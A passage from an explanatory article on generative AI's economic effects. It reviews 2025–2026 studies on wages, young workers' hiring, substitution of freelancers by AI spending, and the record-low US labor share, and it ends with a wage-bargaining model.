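| Employers | 0 | 0 | +$2,370 | +$1,820 |
| Model owner | 0 | +$1,590 | 0 | +$170 |
| Workers | −$2,000 | −$1,360 | −$2,000 | −$1,720 |
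| **Total** | **+$4,000** | **+$2,820** | **+$1,930** | **+$1,000** |

Competition produces the largest total gain and gives all of it to customers, but it is hard on workers. A model owner's markup raises workers' pay, but an employer's markup does not, since the employer can still get copies for $20. When the model owner and the employer both have market power, each adds a markup, and customers lose most of the benefit.

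If only the chip supplier has market power, the results match the second column, except that the chip supplier gets the $1,590. Competing model owners would pay more for chips and pass the cost on. With market power at all three stages, the chip supplier would add a third markup, and customers would pay still more.

These groups overlap, because workers are also customers and some own shares. A displaced accountant may save a little on many cheaper services, but that will rarely make up for losing half her pay.

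The Aussienomics post objects that the monopolies Wolfers describes would not last. High profits attract rivals, and the scarce input may change from chips to electricity or data centers, so the gains would move from one group of companies to another. Anthropic's recent operating loss partly fits this view, since the company spent much of its revenue on computing power.

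## What do wages, hiring and labor's share show so far?

Since late 2022, pay in the US occupations most exposed to AI appears to have grown more slowly than other pay, and firms have hired fewer young people into them. Total employment in those occupations has held up. Workers' share of national income is at a record low, but it began falling long before AI models were commercially available.

An occupation's exposure is usually measured as the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Bookkeepers have high exposure and construction workers have low exposure. Most studies check whether pay or employment in exposed occupations moved in step with those in other occupations until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then diverged. This method detects only differences between occupations, so it would show no effect if AI lowered everyone's pay by 5%.

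### Lower pay without fewer jobs

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín study industries that depend on knowledge work, such as finance and professional services, in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026). They use a government survey of pay by occupation through 2025 and data through June 2026 that the company Revelio assembles from online profiles and job postings. They compare occupations within the same industry in the survey. In Revelio's data, they compare jobs at the same firm in the same year, so a firm-wide pay freeze can't explain those results.

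The table shows how much inflation-adjusted pay fell in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Year | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay, all workers | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay advertised in job postings | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
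| Starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

Starting pay should react first, because firms rarely cut the pay of people they already employ. But the overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any level of seniority, so some of it probably comes from a change in the mix of new positions or from differences between the samples, rather than from lower pay for the same job.

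Employment did not change detectably, but workers in exposed jobs became less likely to move straight to another employer. The yearly rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level. The rate at which people left for long spells without work hardly changed.

The study measures what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer uses it. Revelio also estimates much of its starting pay data from details such as job title and location, although the fall in advertised pay doesn't depend on those estimates. In the government survey, the size of the effect that Azar and colleagues find depends heavily on how they weight occupations. They find an average pay gap of 4.6% when they give extra weight to occupations that make the exposed and less exposed groups more alike. Without that weighting, their estimates imply a gap of only about 1.3%.

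An earlier version, more boldly titled *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), compared whole firms instead of jobs within them. It found that starting pay fell by 4.5% at exposed firms, with declines of 6.3% for junior and 5.9% for mid-level positions, while senior pay held steady or rose. The main finding holds in the new version, but the mid-level decline is smaller and senior pay no longer shows a rise. The earlier version also found similar declines at small and large firms, whereas the new one finds an effect more than twice as strong at firms with over 250 employees as at those with fewer than 50. The new version also adds the results on job moves.

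The extra pay that college graduates earn has fallen since 2022, and in another paper the same economists estimate that exposure to AI accounts for about 28% of the fall, which they describe as a correlation. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post that reproduces their summary, expresses doubt that AI is driving the change.

### From freelancers to AI

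Spending records can show firms buying less labor and more AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens, a director at the expense-management company Ramp, tracks what Ramp's business customers paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

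Stevens then compares firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The heaviest users spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. A group that had relied on freelancers somewhat less spent 30 cents more. Stevens describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, but 3 cents on the dollar would be 33-fold, and 30 cents only about threefold.

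These ratios don't reliably measure what it costs to replace a freelancer. A firm that spent most of its budget on freelancers in one quarter may have been working on an unusual project, and that spending would then have dropped even without AI. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users' spending was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. The ratios also leave out the cost of the engineers and infrastructure a firm may need to use AI.

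Stevens warns against drawing conclusions about total employment, since demand for people who set up and maintain AI systems could grow faster than freelance work disappears. Freelancers are also unusually easy to replace, because a firm can stop ordering from them without negotiating or paying severance.

### Apollo's estimate

Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a similar result on pay in July. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measure an occupation's exposure by how much of its work people have used Anthropic's Claude to do, and count it as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 out of 1. After ChatGPT's release, real wages in highly exposed occupations grew by a total of 6.7 percentage points less than in the others.

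The highly exposed group contains only 11 occupations, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*. With so few, other changes affecting programmers or call centers after the pandemic could distort the result. Axios also points out that data center construction has raised demand for electricians and builders, who count as less exposed. Their raises would widen the pay gap between the groups without lowering anyone's pay.

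Edlich and Slok find no significant effect on employment and suggest that firms are capturing the gains from AI through lower pay instead of layoffs. Their data can't establish this, because the margin of error on employment runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth, and they measure neither productivity nor profit. In service occupations, where the pay gap was largest at 24%, employment also fell sharply. Both service estimates come from a very small sample, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about the pay figure.

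Some official figures suggest job losses. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites government statistics showing that employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI fell by 0.2% while total payrolls grew by 0.8%.

### Fewer first jobs

Employment has changed most for people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 compared with 110, where November 2022 is 100). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

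Experienced workers show no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly to help with their own work.

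Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several other explanations. Interest rates rose in 2022, but the estimate is almost unchanged when they account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It shrinks only slightly when they account for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, however, used online profiles and job postings and found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI.

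Education matters more. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the shortfall in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may do best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

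Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to other occupations, young people's employment in them rose 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30, so less than half of the decline could be a return to normal.

The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and very few with under ten employees, so it could miss young people who found work at new or tiny businesses.

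### Why the studies disagree

Other research finds little harm, or even gains. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), reports that employment and wages both grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations where AI is most useful. Stevens describes a study of industries across US states, which found that industries more exposed to AI gained jobs and pay, especially for younger and better-educated workers.

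These findings can all be true at once. An occupation can grow and still fall behind others. An industry can gain from AI while its bookkeepers lose, because cheaper services attract customers and the industry hires more of its other staff. A small group can lose many jobs without much effect on total employment, and people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample. Results that end in 2024 also mostly predate AI agents that can do long projects on their own.

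The answer can also depend on how a study measures exposure to AI. Estimates of what AI could do include work that nobody has given it. Records of Claude's use avoid this problem, but Claude's users do not represent the whole workforce.

The results on pay are harder to reconcile. Azar and colleagues find that starting pay fell most for junior positions, including those held by people over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear relationship between exposure and the starting pay of young new hires, although people who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises. ADP records actual base salaries, so its data are more reliable than Revelio's estimates, but it omits the bonuses and stock that are common in exposed professions. Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm and cover only knowledge industries, while the ADP analysis simply compares pay across many kinds of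 work. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same data.

### Labor's share of income

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The full year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

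The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate series for nonfarm businesses, which gives a higher labor share. The table combines the bureau's recent releases with older values from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

| Quarter | Labor share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
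| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. But the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 happened before ChatGPT was released. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

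Inflation explains much of the latest drop. The labor share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by the unit's price. In the second quarter, labor costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Output figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis imply that prices across the economy rose at an annual rate of about 6.4%. That difference alone would lower the share from 53.7% to about 53.0% in one quarter. Productivity grew at an annual rate of only 1.4%, so a sudden surge in output from AI did not cause the drop.

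Phillips blames labor's bargaining position, which worsened markedly over the past five years. This fits the inflation figures, because workers with more leverage might have won raises that matched the higher prices. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reports that more of the economy's gains now go to companies and investors, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a record share for corporate profits. Rising profits show who received the income but not why, since firms could have raised their markups, automated work or paid less for the same work.

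A change in what the economy produces can also lower labor's share. The share falls if sales shift from accounting firms, which spend most of their revenue on staff, to chip makers, which spend a much smaller part of theirs on staff. Gross domestic income also includes the value that equipment loses as it ages. AI chips lose their value quickly, so the more a country spends on them, the more of its income goes to replacing them.

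So far, the measured effects of AI on pay are far too small to explain the decline in labor's share. Edlich and Slok estimate that workers in highly exposed occupations lose $28 billion a year in pay. That is less than 0.1% of income in an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year, while the labor share fell by 0.9 percentage points in a single quarter. Their estimate leaves out less exposed workers, but it would have to be many times larger to explain much of the decline.

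### Weaker bargaining or lower demand?

AI could lower pay by reducing the value of what workers produce, or by giving employers a better alternative when they negotiate. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) sets out the standard account, in which AI that replaces workers reduces demand for them, so both pay and employment fall. If AI only strengthens employers' bargaining position, pay falls but employers have no reason to cut jobs.

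Azar and colleagues found falling pay with steady employment, which may reflect either weaker bargaining power or lower demand for workers who have nowhere else to go. Suppose a town has 100 accountants who cannot easily change professions. If firms now value their work at $38 an hour instead of $40, all 100 may keep their jobs at $38. The opposite pattern, steady pay with less hiring, appears in the ADP data and is just as ambiguous. If custom keeps starting pay at $40, the same drop in demand will lead firms to hire fewer accountants.

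Other observations would separate the two explanations better.

| Observation | If demand fell | If only bargaining weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings and hiring | Fall | Stay the same or rise, since each worker costs less |
| Pay compared with the value of a worker's output | Little change | Falls |
| Pay where AI could do the work but firms do not yet use it | Little change | Falls |
| Pay of workers with strong unions or long contracts | Eventually falls too | Falls less |

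The hiring evidence suggests that demand has fallen, at least for beginners. If young workers had merely become cheaper, firms should have wanted to hire more of them. Lower demand would also weaken workers' bargaining power, because an accountant with fewer job offers has a worse fallback. The drop in moves between employers fits this account, as does Axios's suggestion that executives' talk of replacing people discourages workers from asking for raises or risking a new job.

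Azar and colleagues come closest to a direct test, by measuring how strongly pay affects whether workers leave. If a small pay cut drives many people away, an employer must pay close to what they are worth. After ChatGPT appeared, departures became less sensitive to pay, especially in the most exposed jobs. In a common model of employers' power over wages, a worker whose output is worth V earns

wage = V/(1 + 1/(2s)),

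where s is the percentage by which departures fall when pay rises by 1%. The table applies this formula to their estimates for someone whose output is worth $100 an hour.

| Jobs | s before | s after | Wage before | Wage after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 1.87 | 1.36 | $78.90 | $73.10 | −7% |
| Most exposed fifth | 5.16 | 2.95 | $91.20 | $85.50 | −6% |

Azar and colleagues emphasize that the difference between output and pay grows by a larger percentage in the most exposed jobs. But the implied pay cut is about the same in both groups. Taken literally, this result would mean that employers' greater power lowered pay by a similar amount everywhere, so it could not explain why pay fell further in exposed jobs. Lower demand would then be the likelier reason. But the formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that employers set pay without negotiating and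 that everyone's output kept its value.

Azar and colleagues say that their estimates do not separate the possible causes, and none of the other studies measures what individual workers produce. A proper test would need to compare pay and output at firms that have just gained the ability to replace staff with AI copies and at similar firms that have not. Call centers and software companies already keep detailed records of both.
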